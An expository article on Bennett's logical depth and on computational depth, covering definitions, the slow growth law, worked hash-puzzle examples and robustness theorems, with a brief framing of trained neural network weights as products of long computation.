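# Logical depth, computational depth and the recovery of history from trained neural networks

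## What does it mean for an object to carry evidence of a long computation?

Logical depth measures how much computation went into producing an object, as far as one can tell from the object alone. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM Research, introduced it to capture a property that living things, books and fossils share and that gases, crystals and runs of coin tosses lack. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes it informally as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that produce it.

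Bennett's 1988 paper *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* gives the example of a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a hundred years. Anyone with the equations of motion and the positions and velocities on the first day could calculate every entry, so in a strict sense the table holds no more information than the equations and those starting values. The table is still valuable because it saves its owner from repeating the calculation. A list of coin tosses holds as much information as a list of its length can, because nobody could have worked out its entries beforehand, but it has almost no value.

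Bennett calls what the table has and the coin tosses lack "buried redundancy". A message is redundant when its receiver could have filled in parts of it. The redundancy may lie on the surface, as in a page that repeats one word a thousand times, or it may be buried, so that the receiver could have worked out the contents only through a great deal of computation. On this view, the value of a message is the work its receiver doesn't have to repeat. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes a paper from 1977, before the 1988 paper, in which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin presented Bennett's notion in print for the first time. Chaitin's paper describes a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant" and uses DNA as the example. Bennett held that the most probable explanation of such a sequence is an extremely long evolution.

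### Programs as descriptions

Making this exact requires defining "object", "description" and "work". An object is a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode a book, a genome or a photograph. A description is a program for a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Work is the number of steps the program takes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the count, here 10,000, which fits into 14 bits. The program for the first n digits of pi is similarly short, since it needs only a fixed procedure for computing pi and the number n.

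The choice of programming language changes the answer, but only by a fixed amount, because a compiler of fixed length translates any program from one language into another. In the discussion printed after Bennett's paper, a questioner named Albrecht raised the case of an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone types "H". Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call such a machine simple, and that even on it, complexities would differ from the usual ones by no more than a constant, though a rather large one equal to the information content of the genome. Because of such constants, the theory is of little use for short strings, and Bennett thought depth reasonably robust only for objects longer than a few thousand bits.

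Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. A string that no program shortens appreciably is called *incompressible*, or algorithmically random, and the best one can do is a "print program" that contains the string verbatim.

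No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. Anyone searching for the shortest program will run into short programs that keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will halt. A file compressor such as gzip gives an upper limit on K(x), which is decent for many kinds of data. It would do badly on the table of the moon's positions, because it would find repeated digits but miss the law of gravitation.

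K(x) also takes no account of running time. Andrei Kolmogorov criticized this in the 1965 paper that introduced his definition, and sketched the remedy. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x). Semenov and colleagues cite an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it, while a random number of that size has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 also has a short description, but computing its digits from that description means factoring a 41-digit number. Under a tight time limit, the shortest program lists the digits, but given enough time, a shorter program can compute them from the description. Computers now factor numbers of this size in moments, so the example illustrates the effect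 but understates how severe it can be.

Some artificial strings provably have a short program but no short program that is fast. For any computable time limit t, however generous, some n-bit string is not printed within the limit by any program shorter than n bits, because there are fewer such programs than n-bit strings. Let x be the first such string in dictionary order. A program can find x by running every program shorter than n bits up to the limit, crossing off the strings they print, and printing the first n-bit string left. This program is barely longer than the number n written out, so K(x) is tiny, while K^t(x) is as large as the string itself.

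A program may also receive a second string, y, as input. The conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y), is the number of bits in the shortest program that turns y into x. If y is x itself, the program can be a few bits long, because it only has to copy its input. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) defines K(x|y) and its time-bounded form, K^t(x|y), which counts only programs that finish within t steps. The table of the moon shows why one might want both. Given the equations and the first day's values, the table has a very low K(x|y), because the program only has to do the calculation. If t is too small for the calculation to finish, the equations don't help and K^t(x|y) is high.

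Algorithmic probability, P(x), is the chance that a universal computer running a random program outputs x and halts. Bennett pictures a monkey typing the program on a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1. The monkey types a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries, and a particular 30-bit program about a thousand times less often. P(x) is the sum of these chances over all the programs that output x, so 1,024 programs of 30 bits contribute as much as one program of 20 bits. By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, P(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, and so, as *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) points out, an object with enough long descriptions must also have a short one. The time-bounded version, P_t(x), counts only runs of at most t steps. When P_t(x) is a very small fraction of P(x), nearly all of x's probability comes from programs that take more than t steps. The formal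 definition of depth starts from this comparison.

### The shortest program as the most plausible origin

The facts so far are about programs, and inferring an object's history from them requires a further step. Bennett's earlier chapter, *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, describes depth as the number of steps "connecting a thing with its plausible origin", and the inference depends heavily on what counts as plausible.

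Bennett uses Occam's razor to rank the possible origins of an object x, treating the programs that output x as rival explanations of it. In the lecture *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2018), Bennett's rule is to prefer the most economical hypothesis, even if the path from it to the phenomenon is long and complicated. Programs are therefore judged by their length, not their running time. Suppose a table of the moon's positions takes up a million bits and a program that calculates it takes up five thousand. A program that just prints the table is much faster, but it contains nearly a million bits that are left unexplained. Bennett's 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* measures this excess exactly. If a program could be shortened by s bits, it contains s bits' worth of ad hoc assumptions, and a monkey typing at random is about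 2^s times more likely to type the shorter version. On this account, an object is evidence of a long computation when every program that produces it quickly needs so many ad hoc assumptions that it would be an unlikely origin.

This is a premise that no theorem in the subject establishes. Bennett's post introduces it with the words "If one accepts", and also relies on the presumed ability of universal computers to simulate every process of physical causation. An obvious objection is that nature contains no universal computer fed with random programs, as *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) observes. The same passage notes that approximations to algorithmic probability have still proved useful for real systems that map inputs to outputs, a finding called simplicity bias. This is decent support for the claim that simple outcomes are common, but depth also requires the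 claim that a hypothesis is not penalized for its running time, which simplicity bias does not support.

Even if we accept the premise, the most plausible history of an object may not be the true one. Bennett's lecture gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. When the row starts from a simple pattern, it grows more intricate, and for a long time its depth increases with the time elapsed. But if it runs for an immense and arbitrary time after reaching equilibrium, it looks like noise. A program that reproduced this state by retracing its history would have to specify the exact number of steps, which takes about n bits for a row of n cells. That program would be no shorter than a print program, so the final state is no longer evidence of the long computation that produced it. Conversely, a structure that seems to have a long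 past might be a freak thermal fluctuation that includes false records of that past.

### Zeros, coin tosses, pi and a fossil

A string of a million zeros has a very short program that runs quickly. Nothing about the string suggests a long history, so it is *shallow*, which means that it has little depth. The results of a million coin tosses are shallow for a different reason. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string can produce it, so a program that contains the whole string and prints it is about as economical as any explanation could be. That program also finishes almost at once, so a string can have high complexity and still have little depth.

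A million digits of pi look like the coin tosses but have a program almost as short as that of the zeros. The abstract of the 1988 paper lists the digits of pi, along with the human body, among things that contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history. Bennett is more cautious in *Complexity in the Universe*, where he considers the second million digits. A short program can produce them by computing pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next million, but no known program is both short and fast. He writes that the string "has the possibility of being deep", but that this remains unproven. A proof would have to show that no program of about the same length is much faster. An ordinary computer finds a million digits of pi in about a second, and the number of steps grows only a little faster than the number of digits, so even if the digits are deep, they are not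 very deep.

The last comparison is between a fossil and a pane of glass that someone has pulverised with a hammer. A single hammer blow explains the powdered glass, whereas the fossil is plausible only as a by-product of a long evolution. Yet the powder would rank very high if organisation were measured by shared information. Its fracture surfaces match atom for atom, so describing two samples together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. Age doesn't determine depth either. An old rock may contain isotope ratios that reveal the approximate year it solidified and still be shallow, because a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful ageing.

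Nobody has calculated the depth of a fossil. The claim that it is deep rests on the lack of any known short recipe for a trilobite that skips the evolution. The claim about pi rests on the same sort of reasoning, though most people will find the claim about the fossil easier to accept.

### Trained networks as the results of computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values using a generator that starts from a single number, the *random seed*. The program then takes a small batch of examples from a dataset, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this update many thousands of times or more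 with fresh batches, whose order usually also depends on a seed. It occasionally saves the current state as a *checkpoint*, so that engineers can resume the run after a crash. The trained network uses the weights from the last update.

Those weights are stored in a file as a string of 112 billion bits (seven billion weights at 16 bits each), so K, K^t and P apply to them directly. These measures don't apply directly to the function that the network computes, and two quite different files can compute the same function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a program's length is easy to measure, but that it is less clear how to measure the complexity of what a network does.

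A trained network is closely analogous to the table of the moon's positions. The training code, dataset and seed correspond to the equations and the first day's positions, and the weights correspond to the table. Given the dataset, the recipe for the weights is short, at least if the run repeats exactly, but following it requires the full training computation. The analogy doesn't establish whether another short program could produce the same weights much faster.

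It also leaves open what an investigator could learn from the weights about the training run that produced them. Bennett's post gives the sun as an example. Its ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its churning gas has probably wiped out nearly all trace of where past sunspots were. Even a trace that survives may be too hard to interpret. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) notes the irony of having information but lacking the computing power to use it, and he calls objects *cryptic* when their plausible origin is hard to find. We can therefore ask whether a fossil, a string of digits or a file of weights shows that a long computation took place, and separately whether anyone can find out which computation it was.

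## How is logical depth defined, and what does the slow growth law say?

In his 1988 paper, Bennett considered and rejected defining an object's depth as the running time of its shortest program. This is the obvious definition if the shortest program is the object's most plausible origin. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, reproduce his successive drafts and point out that the result depends on the choice of universal computer.

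Suppose the shortest program for x has 5,000 bits and runs for a thousand years, and a second program for x has 5,001 bits and finishes in a second. Under the first-draft definition, which sets depth to the running time of the shortest program, x is a thousand years deep. But random coin flips are only twice as likely to produce the slow program as the fast one, so x is very poor evidence of a thousand years of computation. A small change to the programming language could also make the fast program the shorter of the two, and the depth of x would drop to one second. K(x) would hardly change, because it depends only on the length of the shortest program.

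Bennett's second draft therefore defines the depth of x at significance level s as the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. With s = 20, x counts as deep only if every program within 20 bits of the shortest is slow, and a change of programming language that adds or removes a few bits no longer matters much.

This draft mishandles cases in which many programs have the same length. Suppose x has one slow program and 1,024 fast programs that are each ten bits longer. The monkey is as likely to type some fast program as the slow one, yet at s = 5 this draft excludes all the fast ones.

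Algorithmic probability takes every program into account. In the third version, x is *t-deep with b bits of confidence* if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

The string x is deep at level b if fewer than one in 2^b of the monkey's runs that output x finish within t steps. The 1,024 fast programs supply half of the probability, so x is not deep at any meaningful level.

Bennett preferred a fourth version, which returns to individual programs. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* puts it in words: x is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that computes x in less than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. The corresponding formula, from Bennett's 2018 lecture, is

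D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s },

where U is the universal computer, T(p) is the running time of the program p, and |p| is its length. The program p is itself a string of bits, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity K(p), and |p| − K(p) is the number of bits by which one could shorten it.

The fourth version compares a fast program with its own shortest description, whereas the second compares it with the shortest program for x, so the two can disagree about a program. Suppose a program contains the results of a thousand coin tosses and uses them to guide a search that finds x quickly whatever the results were. The second version disregards this program because it is much longer than the shortest program for x. The fourth version counts it as a good explanation, because the coin tosses are incompressible and weren't chosen to produce x, so they aren't ad hoc assumptions. It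 is unknown whether this ever makes a large difference. Bennett thought there might be objects that are "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow", with a high chance of arising fast but no single program that is both small and fast.

*On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) proves that the third and fourth versions nearly agree. Suppose first that every program producing x within d steps is compressible by s bits. Then for each of these fast programs, there is a program s bits shorter that reconstructs it and runs it. The shorter program is 2^s times as probable, so P(x) is at least about 2^s times P_d(x), and x is deep by the third version. Conversely, suppose that the fast programs supply less than 2^(−b) of P(x). Multiplying the probability of each by 2^b would keep their total below P(x), so by the coding theorem each has a description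 about b bits shorter than itself. The description also has to include b, which takes K(b) bits, roughly the logarithm of b. The running time is the same in both versions, and only the significance level shifts, by this small amount.

### Significance as statistical confidence

The parameter s (or b) works like the significance level of a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that x arose in fewer than d steps. If x is d-deep with 20 bits of significance, believing the null hypothesis is like believing that a fair coin came up tails 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million tries. The 5 percent level commonly used in science corresponds to a little over four bits.

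Reading 20 bits of significance as a one-in-a-million chance that a fossil originated quickly assumes that random programs are a fair sample of possible origins. Someone can reject this premise and still accept all the mathematics.

The number of steps measures how much computation the object is evidence of, and the significance measures how strong that evidence is. A microscopic fossil can be evidence of a very long evolution. A deep string sent through a noisy channel is still evidence of nearly the same amount of computation when it arrives, but the evidence is weaker. A single score would have to fix an exchange rate between steps and significance, and *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* lists the absence of such a rate among the advantages of depth.

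### A worked example

A chain of puzzles shows how the two numbers trade off. A *hash function* quickly turns an input of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length. To solve each puzzle, we hash a block of text together with 0, then with 1, then with 2, and stop at the first number, called the *nonce*, for which the hash begins with k zeros. The first block is some fixed text, and each later block consists of the previous nonce and its hash. Let x be the list of nonces after N rounds.

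Each hash has a 2^(−k) chance of beginning with k zeros, so a search takes about 2^k hashes, and the nonce is about k bits long. For k = 20 and N = 1,000, a search takes about 1.05 million hashes, the whole chain takes about 1.05 billion, and the list is about 20,000 bits long. The program that generates it contains only the hash function, the first block, and the numbers k and N, so it hardly grows as the chain gets longer.

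If no program can find a nonce except by trying candidates, and the list has no other short description, then the depth of the list at s = 0, or as close to it as the constants in the theory allow, is about N·2^k, or 1.05 billion hashes. Nobody has proved these assumptions for any hash function in practical use.

A longer program can compute fewer hashes, for example by including some of the nonces. Each nonce adds about k bits to the program and saves about 2^k hashes, so s extra bits can hold s/k nonces and leave (N − s/k)·2^k hashes to compute. With s = 10,000, the program contains 500 of the nonces and searches for the other 500, which takes about 524 million hashes.

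But depth is the *least* running time at a given significance, and there is a much better use for 10,000 bits. Instead of giving half the nonces in full, the program can give roughly the first ten bits of every nonce. It then starts each search close to the answer and tries about a thousand candidates instead of a million. The whole chain takes about a million hashes, some 500 times fewer than before. So (N − s/k)·2^k is only an upper limit on the depth. A better estimate is

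N·2^(k − s/N),

because each extra bit per nonce halves the remaining search. At s = 20,000 the program contains practically the whole list, and all it has to do is print it.

The list is evidence that somebody computed at least half a billion hashes, with about 1,000 bits of significance, and that somebody computed at least a million, with about 10,000 bits. Even 1,000 bits is far stronger evidence than any experiment provides, so long as the assumption about shortcuts holds.

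### Sudden drops in depth

Depth falls smoothly as s rises in this example, but it can also drop sharply. In *Robustness of Logical Depth*, Antunes, Souto and Teixeira prove, for the second version of the definition, that for every large enough n some n-bit string has depth at least 2^n at one significance level and only about n log n at another level that is higher by a constant. For n = 1,000, the first number has 302 digits and the second is around 10,000.

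The 2017 paper by Antunes and colleagues contains an even more extreme result for Bennett's preferred version: a single extra bit of significance can lower the depth by more than any computable function of n. For each length n, take the string whose shortest program runs longest. That running time must grow faster than any computable function, since otherwise one could compute K(x) by running every program for that long and seeing which ones output x. Once s reaches about n, the print program is short enough to count, and it runs fast. The depth therefore falls from an uncomputably large number to a modest one in about n steps of one bit each. At least one step must lower the depth by the average amount or more, and even that average grows faster than any computable function of n. The drop is bounded by the *busy beaver* function, which is the longest time that any halting program of at most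 n bits can run.

Bennett introduced the significance level s to make depth stable, and *Robustness of Logical Depth* concludes that it fails to do so. This criticism is fair when someone reports an object's depth at a single value of s as though it were the object's only depth. It is weaker against the full curve of depth as a function of s, which for such a string changes abruptly at some point. It also does not affect the theorem for which Bennett most needed the parameter.

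### The slow growth law

If someone adds a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient solution, the flask will soon be full of bacteria. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the same change without the first bacterium, because the culture has less free energy than the nutrient, yet nobody expects bacteria to appear in a sterile flask overnight. Bennett suggested that some other law prevents organized complexity from increasing quickly, except with low probability, and he held that any proposed measure of complexity should obey such a law. Logical depth does, and the growth of the culture is consistent with it, because the first bacterium already contains nearly all the culture's depth and copying it a billion times adds very little.

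The *slow growth law* has a version for deterministic processes and a version for random ones. In the deterministic version, a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. To see why, suppose that x has depth d at significance s. Then some program p outputs x in d steps, and p is compressible by less than s bits. Suppose also that a process with a description q turns x into y in t steps. Joining p and q gives a program that outputs y in about d + t steps. Since anyone who has the joined program can read p off it, its shortest description can't be appreciably shorter than the shortest description of p. The joined program is therefore compressible by less than s + |q| bits, plus a constant c. It follows that

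D_(s + |q| + c)(y) ≤ d + t + a small overhead.

The process can add its running time to the depth. It can also add the length of its description to the significance, because a long description might contain a deep object. For a simple process, with a description of a few hundred bits, the loss is small.

A random process needs a different argument, because its coin tosses are part of q and may run to millions of bits. Under the law, for any number j, the chance that a random program turns x into something deeper than d + t (plus overhead) at significance s + j is at most 2^(−j), up to a constant factor. For this to happen, the joined program would have to be compressible by at least s + j bits, although p alone is compressible by less than s. The other j bits would have to come from regularities in the coin tosses or from a coincidence between the tosses and p. Few strings are compressible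 by j bits, as the counting argument for incompressible strings showed, so the chance of tossing one is about 2^(−j). A fast random process can therefore produce a deep object, but the bound on the probability halves with each added bit of significance.

Both versions apply to the input as a whole. Two shallow strings can be deep when taken together, so a fast process that receives both can produce a deep string without violating the slow growth law.

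Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, found a very short proof of the deterministic version for infinite sequences. They work with *strongly deep* sequences. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t, P_t becomes a vanishing fraction of P as one looks at longer and longer initial stretches of the sequence. Let F be a process with a computable time limit, and let p now stand for any computable way of assigning probabilities to its inputs. The process carries these over to its outputs: the probability q(y) is the sum of p(x) over all the inputs x that F turns into y. Now give each input x the weight

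p(x) · P(y) / q(y), where y = F(x).

The inputs that lead to a particular y have weights that add up to P(y), so all the weights together add up to at most 1. Algorithmic probability is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as any such set of weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. Hence P(x) is at least a constant times p(x)·P(y)/q(y), and dividing by p(x) gives

P(x) / p(x) ≥ constant · P(y) / q(y).

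If the output is strongly deep, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the left-hand side does too, and the input must have been strongly deep already.

Strong depth is a much stricter property than the depth of a fossil. No computable sequence has it, including the digits of pi, and neither does any random sequence. The standard example of a strongly deep sequence is the list of which programs eventually halt. Bienvenu and Porter also show that a program with an endless supply of coin tosses has probability zero of computing a strongly deep sequence, even with no limit on its running time. Doty and Moser defined depth for two more limited kinds of computation, machines with a fixed, finite memory and computations that take polynomial time, and proved a slow growth law for each, so the law evidently doesn't depend on the details of Bennett's definition.

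### A string that is provably deep

The evidence that the nonces are deep rests on an unproved assumption, and so does the evidence for fossils and the digits of pi. Some strings need no such assumption. Bennett constructs one with an argument much like the one that produced a string with a short program but no short, fast one. Choose a length N of more than a few thousand bits, and consider this algorithm:

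A program simulates every computation of fewer than 2^N steps and adds up the probability that these computations give to each N-bit string. It then prints the first string, in dictionary order, whose total is less than 2^(−N/2).

Such a string must exist. There are 2^N strings of N bits, and if each had a probability of at least 2^(−N/2), the probabilities would add up to at least 2^(N/2), when they can't add up to more than 1. Let x be the string that the algorithm prints. Its probability from fast computations is below 2^(−N/2) by construction. Its probability from all computations is much higher, because the algorithm itself is a program for x. The algorithm consists of a fixed text of c bits and the number N, which takes about log N bits to write, so P(x) is at least about 2^(−log N − c). Dividing one by the other shows that x is 2^N-deep with about

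N/2 − log N − c

bits of confidence. If N is 10,000 and c is 3,000, this comes to nearly 2,000 bits, for a depth of 2^10,000 steps, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Nobody will ever see this string and recognize it. A computation of 2^N steps can read a program of up to 2^N bits, so the number of programs to simulate is exponential in 2^N. The algorithm needs memory exponential in N and time doubly exponential in N, which Bennett calls "utterly nonphysical". The slow growth law also rules out any other simple, fast way of making the string. Someone could get it by chance from coin tosses, with a probability of one in 2^10,000, but would have no practical way to tell it apart from other results. The construction proves that deep strings exist, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular real-world object is deep.

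### How much depends on the computer

A change of universal computer alters K(x) by at most a constant. Depth is less robust, because computers differ in speed as well as in language. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. An object that is a billion steps deep on the second machine might be a billion billion steps deep on the first. In general, depth is the same on all reasonable machines only up to a polynomial in the number of steps and, in the significance, up to an additive constant and a term of order log b. The slow growth law, stated for machines in general, holds up to the same terms. The difference between one billion and two billion steps is therefore meaningful only once everyone has agreed on a machine, while the difference between a polynomial and an exponential number of steps remains whichever machine is used.

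The additive constant, a few thousand bits, makes the theory unreliable for short strings. The list of 1,000 nonces stays deep up to a significance level of about 20,000 bits, well above the constant. A chain of 50 nonces stays deep only up to about 1,000 bits, so on a different machine the program that prints the nonces might be as short as the program that searches for them. The list would then be no evidence that the search was run.

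Another choice is whether the machine is serial or parallel. Bennett once said that the pull-tab of a beer can was deep, because it is wildly implausible except as a by-product of biological evolution and a civilization. Asked whether the tab was as complex as the civilization, he replied that it depended partly on the machine. A parallel computer that simulates the history behind the tab can also simulate everything else such a civilization would plausibly produce, without taking longer. The civilization is then deeper than the tab only if it contains things that a civilization producing beer cans wouldn't plausibly have made. A serial computer has to simulate the processes one after another, so the gap in depth may be wider.

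This effect is large for the chain of nonces. A machine with several million processors could usually find each nonce in a single round by testing all the plausible candidates at once. It would still need about 1,000 rounds, because each puzzle depends on the solution to the previous one. The depth of the list is therefore about a billion sequential hashes on a serial machine and about 1,000 on the parallel one.

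### What one can prove about a given object

No algorithm computes depth, for the same reason that no algorithm computes K(x). But *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* notes that one can prove a deep object deep, with exponential effort, though one can't prove a shallow object shallow. The third version of the definition, in which x is t-deep if P_t(x)/P(x) is small, shows why. One can compute P_t(x) by running every program for t steps, although this takes a great deal of computation. One can't compute P(x), but one can approach it from below by running programs for longer and longer and adding the probability of each new one that outputs x. If x is deep, the ratio will eventually fall below 2^(−b), which proves that x is deep. If x is shallow, the ratio will stay above 2^(−b), but one can never be sure that some small program, still running, won't eventually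 output x.

Errors therefore tend to make a string seem more random and less deep than it is. A string that looks like coin tosses may be the output of a small, slow program that nobody has thought of. Bennett regards such errors as a normal feature of science, because at any time there are phenomena that people don't yet understand.

When the process that made an object is known, the slow growth law gives an upper limit on the object's depth without searching through programs. If a computer can simulate the process in t steps from a simple, shallow starting point, the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t. For the list of nonces, the limit is about a billion hashes, which anyone can work out by reading the program.

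Proving a lower limit is much harder, because one has to show that no equally simple cause could have produced the same object faster. That means ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has invented. For the nonces, the proof depends on the unproved assumption about the hash function. For physical systems, it depends on an unsolved problem in the theory of computation. A computer with N bits of memory can run for up to about 2^N steps before it must repeat itself, so it might produce objects whose depth is exponential in N, but nobody has ruled out that every such computation has a shortcut that takes only a polynomial number of steps. This is the P versus PSPACE problem, which asks whether every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time. While it remains open, nobody can prove that a system generates more depth than a polynomial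 in the memory it uses.

Most complexity theorists doubt that such shortcuts always exist, and many make the stronger assumption that *cryptographically strong pseudorandom generators* exist. These programs expand a short random seed into a long output that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Bennett notes that if such generators exist, computers with limited memory can produce exponentially deep objects, and so can any physical system that behaves like such a computer. One could then prove that a process typically produces deep objects, even though checking that any particular one is deep would take exponential work. Similarly, one can prove that coin tossing nearly always produces incompressible strings, but one can't prove in general that a given string is incompressible.

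## How does computational depth measure the same thing in bits?

To find an object's logical depth, one chooses a significance level in bits and reads off a number of steps. Computational depth turns this round: one chooses a number of steps and reads off a number of bits. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, define it as

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x),

the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, minus the length of the shortest program with no time limit. They first published the idea in 2001, as a cleaner alternative to Bennett's definition.

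Computational depth measures how many more bits a program needs to produce its output within a time limit t than it would need with no limit. A program that prints the table of the moon's positions from a stored copy is about a million bits long, and one that calculates the table is about five thousand. The depth of the table is about 995,000 bits if t is too small for the calculation to finish, and zero if t is large enough.

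### One curve, read in two directions

We can imagine plotting K^t(x) against t for three strings of a million bits each: the results of a million coin tosses, a million zeros, and a list of 50,000 nonces, each 20 bits long, from a chain of hash puzzles like the one described earlier. We assume that a hash takes 1,000 steps and that the program that searches for the nonces is 5,000 bits long.

None of the graphs starts before about a million steps, because it takes that long to write the string. From there on, the graph for the coin tosses is flat at about a million bits, since extra time doesn't help compress them. The graph for the zeros is also flat, at perhaps 300 bits. Both strings therefore have a depth of about zero at every t.

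The graph for the nonces starts near a million bits and ends at 5,000. The full search takes about 52 billion hashes, or 52 trillion steps. With half that time, the program needs one extra bit for each nonce, so K^t(x) is 55,000. With a thousandth of the time, about 51 billion steps, it needs ten extra bits for each nonce, and K^t(x) is 505,000. Every halving of the time adds another 50,000 bits, until at about 50 million steps the program has to contain the whole list. (As before, this assumes that nobody can find a nonce except by trying candidates.)

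This graph shows both kinds of depth. Logical depth is the time the curve takes to fall to a chosen height above its final level. For a height of 50,000 bits, that is 26 trillion steps. Computational depth is the curve's height above its final level at a chosen time. At 51 billion steps, that is 500,000 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that Bennett's second draft describes the same trade-off with the coordinates reversed.

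The reversal changes where the measure is unstable. Logical depth jumps where the graph has a long plateau, because allowing one more bit of program there saves an immense amount of time. Computational depth hardly changes along a plateau, but it jumps where the graph has a cliff. If a string has one short program and no other program much shorter than the string itself, raising t by one step can lower its depth from nearly its whole length to zero. Computational depth at a single value of t is therefore no more reliable than logical depth at a single value of s.

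Measuring in bits makes some comparisons easier. If someone appends a thousand coin tosses to a deep string, K^t and K both rise by about a thousand bits, so their difference stays about the same. Vereshchagin and Shen prove this up to logarithmic terms, when time limits are measured on a very coarse scale.

### Randomness deficiency

Suppose someone says that a fair coin produced the million zeros. The low probability of that outcome is no argument against the claim, because a fair coin gives every string of a million bits the same probability, 2^(−1,000,000). The argument against it is that the zeros have a much shorter description than a typical result would have. If a model gives x the probability μ(x), a code designed for that model spends −log μ(x) bits on x, with logarithms to base 2. The *randomness deficiency* of x is the number of bits by which the shortest program improves on this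 code:

δ(x | μ) = −log μ(x) − K(x).

The deficiency is about 999,700 bits for the zeros and close to zero for a typical series of coin tosses. If the model is true, the chance of a deficiency greater than c bits is at most about 2^(−c), so the deficiency can be used to test the model.

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* applies this test to the hypothesis that x came from a fast program. If the model gives each x the weight 2^(−K^t(x)), the deficiency of x is exactly K^t(x) − K(x), its computational depth. If the weight is P_t(x) instead, the logical depth of x at significance b is the least t for which the deficiency is at most b. Twenty bits of computational depth therefore mean much the same as twenty bits of significance.

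The same paper compares the two measures directly, using the version of logical depth based on P_t(x)/P(x). If b is the lowest significance level at which the logical depth of x is t, then depth^t(x) is at least b, up to a constant. And if depth^t(x) = b, then the logical depth of x at significance

b + min{K(b), K(t)} + a constant

is at most t. (The printed theorem has "at least", but its proof establishes "at most".) The correction is small. For b = 500,000, K(b) is about 19 bits plus a few more to mark where the number ends, and K(t) may be smaller still if t has a simple formula.

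Both parts of the theorem set a limit in the same direction. The shortest fast program is one of the fast programs, so P_t(x) is at least 2^(−K^t(x)), and the significance can't be much greater than the computational depth. But the significance could be much smaller if x has many long, fast programs, like the 1,024 in the earlier example, because computational depth takes only the shortest fast program into account.

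One can replace many long programs with a single short one by running every program for t steps and giving short codes to the most probable outputs. This takes exponentially more time than t, which is a serious problem for realistic computations. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) show that, under a plausible assumption about the hardness of certain problems, the weights 2^(−K^t(x)) dominate every distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A polynomial increase in time would then be enough for this replacement, and the two measures would differ only by a term of order log n.

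There are many deep strings, but they are a tiny fraction of all strings of the same length. The construction that produces one string with a short program but no short, fast one can also produce many such strings. Antunes and colleagues take the first 2^(n/2) n-bit strings, in dictionary order, that no program of n−2 bits or fewer prints within 2^n steps. A slow program can find any of them from its position in the list, which takes n/2 bits, so each has a depth of about n/2 bits even with 2^n steps allowed. For n = 10,000, this gives 2^5,000 strings with a depth of nearly 5,000 bits, but these are only one in every 2^5,000 strings of that length.

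### Depth and average running time

Many algorithms are fast on most inputs and extremely slow on a few. Whether such an algorithm is fast on average depends on how often the bad inputs turn up. Antunes and colleagues answer this for inputs with the weights 2^(−K^t(x)), which favour whatever a short, fast program can produce. An algorithm takes polynomial time on average if and only if its running time on each input x is at most

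2^(c·(depth^t(x) + log |x|))

for some constant c, where |x| is the length of x. It must be fast on shallow inputs, but with c = 1 it may take about a million times as long on an input with 20 bits of depth.

The average stays low because deeper inputs are rarer. Multiplying the weight 2^(−K^t(x)) by 2^(depth^t(x)) gives 2^(−K(x)), which sums to at most 1 over all strings. The converse uses a group of 2^r inputs with the same length, the same K^t and roughly the same running time. A program can pick out any member by its position in the group, so no member has a K(x) much above r. This gives a minimum depth for the whole group. If its members ran for much longer than the bound allows, the group alone would make the average too high.

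Without a time limit, every depth is zero, and the theorem becomes an older one by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi: under the weights 2^(−K(x)), an algorithm that is fast on average is fast on every input. This is because the worst inputs of each length have short descriptions and are therefore fairly likely.

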